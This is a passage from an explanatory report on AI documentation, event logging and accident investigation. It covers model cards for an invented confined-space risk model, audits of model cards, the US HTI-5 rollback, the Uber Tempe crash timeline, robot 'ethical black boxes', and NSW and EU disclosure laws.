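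None of the three documents could show why this tank scored 12, because they describe a dataset, a model or a product in general. To find out what happened on the day, an investigator needs an event log, a time-stamped record of what the system did.

### A card for the confined-space model

Suppose the plant's supplier had written an honest card, with the headings slightly adapted. All the details are invented.

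| Entry | Text of the entry | Would it have warned the supervisor? |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Version 3.2; does not learn after release | No |
| Intended use | Ranking permits so that safety staff inspect the riskiest jobs first | **Yes** |
| Uses to avoid | Approving entry without an inspection of the space | **Yes** |
| Inputs | Gas reading before entry, length of job, length of shift, crew size. Residue is not an input | **Yes** |
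| Outcome predicted | An injury that cost at least one working day | No |
| Training data | 41,000 permits from 60 sites, including 1,900 tank entries, 40 of them into tanks with sludge | **Yes** |
| Test results | AUC of 0.84 on permits held back from the same sites | No, it would have reassured him |
| Results by type of job | Tanks with sludge: too few to test | **Yes** |
| Known limits | The score takes no account of gas released after work begins | **Yes** |

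The model's AUC of 0.84, the figure a salesperson would quote, is respectable, but it measures how well the model ranks all the held-back permits together and doesn't show how well it works for tanks with sludge. If one tank entry in fifty led to an injury, the 40 entries into tanks with sludge would include 0.8 injuries on average, so the model would have had almost no injuries in such tanks to learn from.

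The two entries about use would have mattered most to the employer, before it set the limit at 30. The tool was meant to help decide where to inspect, but the plant used it to decide whether to inspect at all. Someone who had read the card would have known that the supplier advised against this.

When such a card is on file, an inspector can establish what the supplier told the plant and ask who there read it. This makes it harder for the employer to claim ignorance, but it also gives the supplier an obvious reason to rule out every use. On a product that scores permits for confined spaces, the warning "Not for safety-critical decisions" protects only the supplier. A supervisor can act on a specific limit, such as the missing residue input.

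But he would probably never have seen the card. Suppliers send documents to the people who buy a product, and a supervisor with a crew waiting won't look for a PDF. The experiments on over-reliance suggest that people do better when they know where an AI is weak, so the line about residue should appear on the screen next to the score.

### What the audits found

Few real cards disclose this much. The usual baseline is a 2024 analysis by Liang and colleagues of 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) reports that, in this analysis, the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact were among those that developers completed least often. It also cites an analysis of 61,665 cards that found an ethics section in only 16.8%.

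*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face model cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered uses to avoid, though often superficially. Only about 20% discussed how to interpret the model. Many cards mentioned limitations, but few described them in depth.

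The two audits' findings on evaluation seem to conflict. It was among the sections least often filled in in the 2024 audit, but nearly every card in the 2025 audit had one. Differences between the samples probably explain much of this. Mamirov and colleagues picked 100 cards to cover different kinds of model, while the other audit's 32,111 cards will include many that hobbyists uploaded and then neglected. Both audits found that cards document limitations poorly.

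The cards also had no common layout. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names across the 100 cards, and information about how to use the model appeared under 97 of those names. A buyer comparing two products therefore can't look up the same heading in both, and if a heading is missing, the information may be under a different one.

They then scored the public documentation of 50 models against a weighted list of disclosures they considered desirable. A search tool gathered the material, and three language models voted on whether each item was detailed, merely mentioned or absent, all for less than $3. Documentation from xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic earned about 80% of the points, while most providers fell below 60%. Disclosures about hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with apparent confidence, were worth four points per model, and the 50 models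 lost 124 of the 200 points available. That is discouraging for anyone who uses a language model to draft lockout procedures, because the model could invent a waiting time.

The scores and company ranking in *AI Transparency Atlas* deserve less weight than its count of section names. In the same year, xAI got 14 out of 100 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which used different questions and relied on human scorers. The *Atlas* scorecard has no entry for a model's known limits, and the nearest equivalent, uses to avoid, counts for 3% of the total. The paper also describes its method carelessly, giving the number of subsections as 23 but listing 36.

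### Disclosed, but somewhere else

Both audits could be unfair to developers who put information in a technical report instead of the card. *ES-Trace* tested how much difference this makes. Xu and colleagues took 26 code-writing models from 10 publishers and looked for evidence on 20 aspects of their development, such as consent, privacy, licensing, wages and energy use. A language model answered five yes-or-no questions about each aspect in each document and had to supply a supporting passage for every yes. Xu and colleagues checked its reliability on 230 cases that people had also labelled.

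They scored each model twice, first on its card alone and then on the card plus the documents it referred to, 77 in all. They also compared newer releases with older ones.

| | Card alone | Card and linked documents |
|---|---|---|
| Average disclosure score, out of 5 | 1.77 | 2.82 |
| Large falls in disclosure from one release to the next | 14 | 7 |
| Large rises | 7 | 16 |

The linked documents suggested that these developers were becoming more open, although the cards alone suggested the opposite. For example, all 26 cards lacked the standard field for carbon emissions, but technical papers gave emissions information. One automated tool found the paper for the OLMo 2 model but still listed the model's energy use as missing, even though the paper reported it as 131 megawatt-hours.

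So a low score in a card-only audit is weak evidence that a developer is hiding something. But evidence about working conditions, fair wages and legal employment was scarce even in the full set of documents.

However, an auditor and a supervisor need different things from a document. Xu and colleagues count a fact as disclosed if a reader can find it by following the links. A warning about sludge on page 60 of a linked report would raise the supplier's score without making the crew safer. *ES-Trace* also concerns the ethics of how companies built their models, not the conditions under which the models fail. None of the three audits covered the specialist products that safety departments buy. Suppliers of those products may write better documents for paying customers, or may write none.

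### Why the same faults recur

Developers document a model's architecture because they already know it. To document its limits, they have to test unusual cases and publish results that make the product look worse. Mamirov and colleagues add that documentation is mostly voluntary and that the necessary knowledge is split between teams, since engineers know the model, safety staff know the risks and communications staff decide what to publish. Because there is no agreed standard for what a model card must contain, a supplier can leave out the limits and still say that it published one.

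Cards also go out of date. According to Mamirov and colleagues, developers rarely revise the documents after a major update, and many don't record which version a document describes. Xu and colleagues found references that led to evidence about the wrong model or the wrong release. At the plant, a card for version 3.1 might list residue as an input, although version 3.2 no longer uses it. A supervisor who had read that card would wrongly believe that the score of 12 took the sludge into account, and would be worse off than one who had never seen it. Every card should state which version it describes, so that users can compare it with the version number on their screen.

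The card also describes only the model, while the employer uses a product built on it. A safety supplier may take a general language model, instruct it to keep hazard assessments to one page and connect it to a library of old procedures. If the product omits a hazard to stay within one page, the underlying model's card will not show the omission. System cards should provide this information, but Mamirov and colleagues find many of them too general to act on, and others incomplete or unavailable to outsiders.

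A Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance illustrates how much can go wrong outside the model. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that within three months the agency in charge had sent compliance demands to four of the six AI suppliers. The complaints were about late decisions, apparently inaccurate denials and an online portal that wasn't ready at launch. Of these problems, even a perfect model card could have warned of the denials at most.

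### The American rule on health software

US regulators require something close to a model card for predictive tools in medical-records software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies such software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, an ONC rule called HTI-1, issued in January 2024, has required certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to make 31 facts about the tool available to users.

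Nonalgorithmic lists the main facts that model documents give users: who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, the data it learned from, how the developer validated it, how well it performs, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. The first version of Epic's sepsis model had poor results, and one likely reason was that it used antibiotics as an input. A clear account of its inputs and validation, available to every user, might have drawn attention to the problem sooner.

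ONC is now ending the duty. It published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, and most of the rule takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the US Government Accountability Office. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) explains that the rule also removes developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools, including the duty to monitor whether performance drifts over time. The $1.55 billion is the estimated saving from the whole rule, not just from dropping the model cards.

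ONC proposed from the start to cut its model card requirements, and it did so in the final rule, though it gave up many other proposed cuts. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that ONC had proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria but in the end dropped 14 and revised seven.

### Did anyone read the cards?

ONC set out its reasons at length in the proposed rule, which appeared in the Federal Register (2025) on 29 December 2025:

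- **Use:** Developers had reported that most clinicians lack the time or the technical background to use the information while treating patients. ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified any of it.
- **Benefit:** In 2024 ONC had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis models alone. It had since found no published research showing that the duty helped hospitals to choose or use AI well.
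- **Fairness:** The duty applied to certified software and not to the many other companies that sell similar tools, and ONC had no authority to cover them all.
- **Innovation:** Developers called the duty burdensome, and a January 2025 executive order had told agencies to review rules that might hold back American AI.

Nonalgorithmic's account of the final rule gives similar reasons and adds that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal rule against discrimination. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule, presents the changes as a way to free developers' time and bring more competitors into the market.

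There is little evidence on how much people use the cards. For the claim about clinicians, ONC cites a letter from the EHR Association, which represents the companies that had to write the cards. The letter is dated 16 April 2025, fifteen weeks after the duty began. ONC doesn't report how often users opened a card, though software that displays the cards could presumably record that. ONC concludes that its earlier belief in the value of the information "was incorrect", but a lack of public evidence doesn't establish this. Hospitals could use the cards when choosing software, and they seldom publish the minutes of those meetings.

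ONC has a stronger case about benefits. It had predicted a large, specific benefit, and a year later nobody could point to a hospital that had dropped a bad model because of a card. Epic's own figures offer some support, showing that over 100 organisations were still running the original sepsis model in August 2025, more than seven months after the duty began. They may have kept it for other reasons, such as the work involved in switching, but the cards had evidently not led them to drop it.

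### The objections

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some argued that ONC was thinking of the wrong readers, and that the hospital's purchasing, governance and safety teams are the ones who need a card. This is the best of the objections, because a committee can refuse to buy a sepsis model, or later compare its results with the developer's promises, while a nurse on a night shift can't switch to a different one. ONC's sentence about use does mention administrators, but a committee that reads a card before a purchase leaves no public record of having done so either.

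The California Department of Justice had been asking hospitals since 2022 how they check their decision-making tools for racial bias. Attorney General Rob Bonta described their replies in a letter of 27 February 2026 (California Department of Justice, 2026). Many hospitals said they relied on the supplier's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and had little insight into how suppliers built their models. Some had removed race from the data without checking whether this reduced the bias.

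These replies establish that hospitals lacked information, but they don't show that hospitals used it once they had it. The inquiry began more than two years before the first compulsory cards. Bonta also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of some 150 respondents rated transparency as important. That is easy to say in a survey. The adoption of the coalition's own model cards by 36 health systems is stronger evidence that they value transparency, since it takes work, though the letter doesn't report what they did with the cards.

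Bonta's other arguments don't depend on how many people read the cards. If clinicians find them hard to use, ONC could rewrite them. Nearly all acute-care hospitals outside the federal system use certified software, so the duty reached most of the market even though it missed some companies. Federal law also requires health providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs. This will be harder when the supplier no longer has to list the inputs. Hundreds of hospitals will have to do work that one developer used to do, a burden that the California letter says ONC ignored.

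The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers, welcomed the final rule on the day of its release and noted that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, but did not mention model cards.

The case is decent evidence that a legal duty to publish a card doesn't by itself get people to read it. It doesn't show whether cards help the people who do read them, because neither ONC nor its critics measured that. The duty also didn't last long enough for a fair test. Hospitals replace major software slowly, so most will not have made a large purchase while the cards were available.

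A hospital can still ask for the same 31 facts in its purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and again at every update. The list would work almost as well for a chemical plant if "patients" were changed to "jobs". The plant can also run the test that ONC didn't, by giving supervisors the card and the details of ten past jobs and asking which jobs the model is unsuited to score. If they don't identify the job involving the tank with sludge, the supplier should rewrite the card.

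## What can be reconstructed after an accident?

An event log, unlike a model card, records what happened on the day of the accident. Ideally, it is complete enough for an investigator to enter the same data into the same model and get the same output.

| What a replay needs | At the invented plant | How it can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inputs | Gas reading, job length, shift length and crew size as the model received them | The system stores "normal" and discards the number, or someone corrects the permit afterwards |
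| Model version and settings | Version 3.2, with the limit at 30 | The log gives only the product's name |
| Output as displayed | The 12, with any colour, warning or explanation beside it | The database keeps the score but not the screen |
| What the human did, and when | The supervisor saw the score at 8:02 and approved entry at 8:03 | The permit has a signature and a date but no times |
| Later changes by the supplier | Retraining, a new input, a new warning | The supplier overwrites the old version |

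The times of the score and the approval are important evidence. If the supervisor approved the job a minute after seeing the score, he didn't go and look at the tank in between. If he approved it before the score appeared, the model didn't influence him.

A predictive model that has stopped learning should give the same score for the same inputs every time. If the investigator reruns version 3.2 on the recorded inputs and gets 45 instead of the recorded score, something in the record is wrong. Perhaps the gas detector lost its connection and the software filled in a default value, which would explain the accident better than anything in the model's weights. But the supplier has good reason to fix its model quickly after an accident, and may delete the old version when it does. The purchase contract should require the supplier to keep a working copy of each version for several years.

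### Why a hosted model may not repeat itself

Many AI products run on the supplier's computers, where the supplier can replace the model without changing the product's name. The supplier can also change the hidden instructions sent with each request or the library of documents the model consults, and an employer might not notice any of these changes.

Language models add another difficulty, because their answers vary even when nothing has changed. At each step the network gives every possible next fragment of text a score z, and the software picks one at random with probability

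pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that, in the draft lockout procedure for the mixer, "five minutes" has a probability of 70% and "fifteen minutes" 30%. The same request will then produce the dangerous waiting time seven times in ten.

A temperature close to zero makes the software pick the most probable fragment almost every time, but the text can still differ between runs. Computers round after each addition, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and that order can change with the number of requests the computer is handling at once. If two fragments are almost equally probable, the rounding can affect which one is picked, and the rest of the text may then differ.

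Failing to reproduce a language model's answer is weak evidence that the model never gave it. Suppose a supervisor says that an AI assistant told him a tank needed no ventilation, and the investigator asks it the same question 50 times without getting that answer. If the model gives that answer 2% of the time, the chance of missing it in all 50 attempts is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the supervisor could easily be telling the truth. A saved copy of the original answer would show what the assistant told him, and storing one costs the employer almost nothing.

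AI agents carry out a task in several steps, so they need a longer record. It should include each document the agent opened, each command it sent and each reply it received, because one outdated page near the start can lead to errors in every later step.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

Few accidents involving AI are as well documented as the one in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber paid to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was in the driver's seat.

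The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, got data for the whole trip from Uber, identified the exact software version and checked the car's recorded movements against data from Volvo's separate recorders. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline, which is condensed here.

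| Seconds before impact | What the system took Herzberg for | Where it expected her to go | What happened in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | No reaction |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | No reaction |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No reaction |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere | No reaction |
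| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | No reaction |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No reaction |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Too late to steer; held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Vasquez took the wheel at 39 mph |

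The system detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore never worked out that she was following a steady path across the road. The designers also had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the system time to check whether the danger was real and the operator time to take over. By the end of that second, the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had designed the system not to brake that hard merely to reduce the impact. People had chosen these rules, so Uber could explain them to the investigators, even if the software that recognised objects was opaque.

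The companies also used the data to test whether different software would have changed the outcome. Uber's system switched off Volvo's standard emergency braking whenever it was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with that braking active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and Volvo had an interest in the result, but an outside laboratory's track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle supported the finding. Uber ran a simulation with its September 2018 software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

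### What the cameras could not settle

Vasquez told investigators that just before the crash she had been attending to the tablet operators used to report events. The tablet's log showed no interaction at that time. A camera facing her showed that she looked down for about five of the last six seconds, and a streaming service's records showed that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip.

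But the camera recorded only the direction of her gaze. The NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers later told a court that she had been reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the programme played on the passenger seat.

The video of the road was also misleading. Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before impact, which seems to support Vasquez's statement to police that she "came out of nowhere". Four nights after the crash, police drove the same car slowly towards an officer holding a bicycle, in the same lighting, and the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. If investigators had relied on the video alone, they might have concluded that no human could have prevented the crash.

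### Company decisions and legal consequences

The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Most of the evidence about Uber came from interviews and company documents rather than from the car. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan. It trained operators to expect jaywalkers, although its software wasn't designed for them. In less than a year, it had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. But supervisors seldom checked the videos, and Uber couldn't document how often they did.

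An investigator at the chemical plant would have the same problem. The event log would contain the figure of 12 and the supervisor's approval, but the reasons for setting the limit at 30 would be in emails and meeting minutes, if anyone had written them down.

In March 2019 the county attorney who reviewed the case found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, in a one-page letter that gives no reasons (Polk, 2019). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

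Vasquez did neglect her job, so she fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone only in part. Still, the most precise evidence in the case was about her. Investigators could time her glances to a tenth of a second, while Uber kept no record of how often its managers checked on operators. An employer that logs every click by its supervisors but none of its own decisions could create the same imbalance. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages.

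Uber built the driving system, recorded its operation in great detail and employed engineers who could explain its rules to a federal agency. An employer that buys risk scores from a supplier would often have much less information, perhaps only the inputs and the score.

### A flight recorder for robots

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. The name is confusing in a discussion of black-box AI, because this box is meant to make a machine less opaque. The recorder would continuously store what the robot senses and its relevant internal states, to help investigators find out how and why the robot caused an accident.

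*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into a draft standard for robots that work around people. The recorder stores time-stamped sensor readings, commands to the motors, the motors' actual positions and the robot's decisions. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest ones. A plant would therefore have to copy the data soon after an accident, and couldn't rely on them for an injury that appears months later.

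The draft requires the name and contact details of a responsible person, which helps accountability. But the robot's version number, which is needed for a replay, and the "robot decision code and reason" are both optional. Each record has a simple checksum, a number calculated from its contents. This can reveal accidental damage, but anyone who deliberately altered a record could calculate a new checksum. After an injury, the supplier and the employer may each have a motive to alter the log, so both should keep a copy.

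A recorder also has to keep running when normal operation stops, because a log that pauses in maintenance mode would miss some of the most dangerous moments. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) cites a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with robots and similar machines. Only about a fifth of them happened during undisturbed automatic running, and many were associated with troubleshooting.

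In 2021, the professional engineering body IEEE published standard 7001, which sets out five levels of transparency, from minimally acceptable to stringent, for each group of people who need to understand an autonomous system. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* lists investigators as one of these groups, because they have to trace the internal processes that may have led to an accident. An employer could specify one of these levels in its purchase contract, which would be easier to enforce than a promise that a product is "transparent".

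### A staged accident in a warehouse

The same research group stages accidents to find out whether such recorders help. It started with an invented case in the 2020 article, in which an elderly woman called Rose falls from a chair and her care robot doesn't call for help. The investigators use why-because analysis, in which one event counts as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. They find that the robot didn't cause the fall. It failed to raise the alarm because it had lost its connection to the sensors in Rose's home, and because a cleaner's disinfectant had almost certainly damaged the robot's own sensors. The case explains the method well, but the evidence fits together because the researchers made it up.

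In February 2024, Winfield, Webb and colleagues had volunteers act out two accidents in a mock warehouse for *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024). "Paul" wore a real exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps the arms to lift. In the first accident, he argued with his supervisor, "Mike", who fell in the scuffle that followed. In the second, Paul went back to work alone, against advice, and a box fell on his face. Two volunteer investigators, who hadn't seen these events, inspected the scene, interviewed the witnesses and read the recorder's data.

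The recorder was meant to store 12 values every second. Half were to cover the muscle sensors and the decisions based on them, and half the position, force and temperature of the elbow joints. A fault on the day stopped it from capturing any data from the muscle sensors.

| | Mike's fall | Paul's accident |
|---|---|---|
| What witnesses disagreed about | Whether Paul pushed him | Whether Paul made a wrong movement or the exoskeleton failed |
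| What the recorder showed | No arm movement by the exoskeleton at that time | All values dropped to zero |
| What investigators concluded | Paul may not have pushed him | The exoskeleton lost power |
| Their confidence | Low | High |

The evidence about Mike's fall had other weaknesses besides the missing muscle data. A shove can take less than a second, so a recorder that takes one reading a second could miss it. Paul could also have pushed from the shoulder without moving his elbows much.

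The conclusion about the power is more convincing because it rests on two kinds of evidence. A broken data link could also have filled the log with zeros, but Paul remembered that the frame had stopped responding, and the paramedic couldn't move his arm. The power had failed because the researchers disconnected it on purpose, but the log couldn't show the cause.

This was one staged event that two investigators had one day to solve, so it doesn't show how often a recorder would resolve a real dispute. It did lead to useful advice, including an alarm for failed muscle sensors and a design that can't freeze under load when the power fails.

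### Knowing what happened and knowing why

Early supporters of such recorders hoped they would explain decisions as well as list events. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) claims that a log of a robot's internal states would let an investigator discover "exactly why" it made a wrong decision. That is plausible for a robot whose ethical reasoning consists of explicit steps, such as a rule that ranks one danger above another, but a complete log of a neural network's internal states would be as unreadable as its weights.

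The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes a way to assess, after a harmful event, how far an autonomous agent behaved as if it intended the outcome. The method compares the recorded events with counterfactual versions of them. It could help to distinguish a machine that steered towards a harm from one that had little chance of avoiding it. However, it needs a mathematical model of the situation, and somebody has to choose what that model includes.

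Even in Tempe, the investigators didn't fully explain the system's output. One passage of the NTSB report attributes the failure to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian to the lack of a crosswalk. But elsewhere the report describes a system that could recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks and sometimes predict that they would cross. The missing crosswalk therefore explains the wrong predictions about her path better than it explains why the software classified her as a vehicle. The bicycle, the angle or a shortage of similar training examples might have caused that misclassification, but the published timeline doesn't show which.

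Uber could make its cars safer without that answer. It changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions, removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second person back in the car. Someone would have had to test the old software on more people with bicycles to learn whether it would mistake them for vehicles too.

Similarly, a complete log of the tank job would show the four numbers the model received, but not why they produced 12 rather than 20.

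## What does the law require employers and suppliers to disclose?

After the accident in the tank, the worker, his union and a labour inspector might all want the event log, the supplier's test results and the reason for the limit of 30. Whether they have a legal right to these depends on where the plant is. It also depends on the date, because several laws that New South Wales and the European Union have passed since 2024 do not fully apply yet.

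| Law | Who can demand information | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales Digital Work Systems Act | Union officials, from employers | Passed, but waiting for guidelines |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Platform workers and their representatives, from platforms | National laws were due by 2 December 2026 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | People subject to automated decisions, from whoever makes them | Applies |
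| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The public and firms that build on a model, from its maker | Applies, but models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Employers from suppliers, workers from employers, authorities from both | Applies from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Authorities, from manufacturers | Applies from 20 January 2027, with AI requirements to follow by 2 August 2028 |
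| EU Product Liability Directive | Injured people, from manufacturers through a court | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| US Occupational Safety and Health Act | Inspectors, from employers | Applies |

### A right to inspect in New South Wales

New South Wales is the first Australian state to specifically regulate the safety risks of AI at work, according to *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*, a summary by the law firm Mallesons. The state's Digital Work Systems Act 2026 amends its general safety law and covers any algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform. The original bill also covered "software", but parliament removed the word because it might have included email.

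The Act requires employers to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their use of digital work systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. They must do the same when such a system allocates work, and must consider whether it leads to excessive workloads, unreasonable performance metrics, excessive surveillance or unlawful discrimination.

Only the broader duty would be much use in the tank accident, because a model that underestimates a gas hazard fits none of those four risks. Mallesons note that many commentators think the old law already imposed that duty. The government wanted to remove any doubt. OHS Reps' *NSW PASSES DIGITAL WORK SYSTEMS ACT 2026* quotes the responsible minister, Sophie Cotsis, as saying that when a business delegates tasks to a harmful algorithm, "managers are responsible for the human impact".

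The Act adds to disclosure mainly by letting union officials who hold a safety entry permit require the employer's reasonable assistance. These officials can already inspect any work system relevant to a suspected breach, according to *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*, a page from the state regulator, SafeWork NSW. The new power matters for software because an official without a login can inspect very little of it.

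Officials have to give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. This requirement was a late concession and does not appear in NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), the version that the lower house sent to the upper house. A company that refuses to help can be fined up to A$66,770, and an individual up to A$13,310. Employers do not have to help if doing so would break another law.

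The employers' duties and the inspection power do not apply yet. SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* states that the Act received assent on 18 February 2026, but that only the provisions for developing the guidelines have started. The duties and the inspection power can start no earlier than a month after the regulator publishes those guidelines, and by early December there was no sign that it had. A draft must first go through four to six weeks of public consultation, so even if one were published in mid-December, the earliest start would be mid-February 2027, weeks before the state election due in March. The opposition has promised to repeal the changes if it wins.

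Business groups object that officials could access emails, payroll and personnel files. The Policymaker's *Digitisation, not dehumanisation* replies that workers' representatives need to see how these systems allocate work, and that officials may use the power only for safety concerns and within the guidelines. Nobody outside the regulator has seen those guidelines in final form.

Even at its fullest, the power would cover only what the employer has. An official at the plant could see the score, the inputs and the limit of 30, but not training records that the supplier never handed over. Holding Redlich, another law firm, expects employers to rely on their suppliers when assessing these systems. LSJ, the journal of the state's Law Society, predicts that compliance will depend on being able to explain how digital work allocation operates in practice. An employer in New South Wales should therefore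 have the supplier promise help in the purchase contract.

State inspectors are better placed than union officials because existing law lets the regulator demand documents and answers from anyone it reasonably believes can give information about a possible breach. That could include the supplier.

The rest of Australia may follow New South Wales. ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), a press release from the country's main union federation, reports that a review of the national model safety laws has called for a strategy on AI. If the model laws are changed to cover the same matters, New South Wales must review its own Act.

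### What platforms must tell their workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives a narrower group of workers stronger rights. It covers companies, such as food delivery firms, that organise people's work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, workers generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company.

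The platform must disclose by a worker's first day that it uses such systems, what kinds of decisions they make or support, the main parameters they consider, and how much each one matters. Workers can ask for an explanation of an individual decision, and the platform must give written reasons if it suspends or closes their account. It must also assess whether its systems could cause accidents or stress among its employees. Workers' representatives may bring in an expert, and the platform must pay if it has more than 250 workers in the country.

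A courier could therefore learn that delivery speed counts for more than customer ratings. The directive does not entitle the courier to the training data or the system's error rate. A ranking of parameters can also be misleading, because it can change depending on how an analyst groups the inputs.

The chemical plant's workers would have to rely on an EU directive from 1989, because the plant is not a platform. The directive requires employers to have a risk assessment and to consult workers about the safety consequences of new technology. If the plant introduced risk scores without consulting anyone, it probably broke the national version of the consultation rule. But the directive doesn't give anyone a right to know how the model calculated a score.

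### What the AI Act will require

Most of the disclosure duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for recruiting workers, monitoring their performance, and allocating tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits.

| What the Act requires | Who benefits | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Authorities | Design, data, testing and risk management, which the supplier keeps for ten years |
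| Instructions for use | The employer | Purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks, how to interpret outputs and, where appropriate, facts about the training data |
| Event logs | The supplier and employer, and authorities on request | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, kept for at least six months |
| Human oversight | The people who review outputs | Means to understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, and override or stop it |
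| Notice | Workers and their representatives | The fact that the employer is about to use a high-risk system |

The instructions for use are in effect a compulsory model card, and an employer could refuse to buy a product whose instructions are too vague. An investigator would learn far more from the technical documentation, but neither the employer nor an injured worker has a right to see it.

The Act does not list the fields a log must contain, except for certain biometric systems, so a log could be lawful and still omit the exact gas reading or the time of the approval. An employer should also keep logs for years rather than the six-month minimum, since a lawsuit over an injury can easily begin after six months.

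The Act requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not require the employer to measure how often they catch wrong outputs.

### Later dates and a long exemption

These duties were meant to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, postponed them less than a week before that date. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, including employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

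The Omnibus also spelled out an exemption for existing systems. If a supplier lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but systems for private employers have no such deadline.

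This gives suppliers an incentive to launch early and then avoid major improvements. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new accident records would count as a significant change in its design. Employers now have reason to ask when a product was first sold, because two similar products could come with very different paperwork.

The Omnibus weakened employers' and suppliers' existing duty to ensure that staff have a sufficient understanding of AI. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

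### Would the Act cover the tank model?

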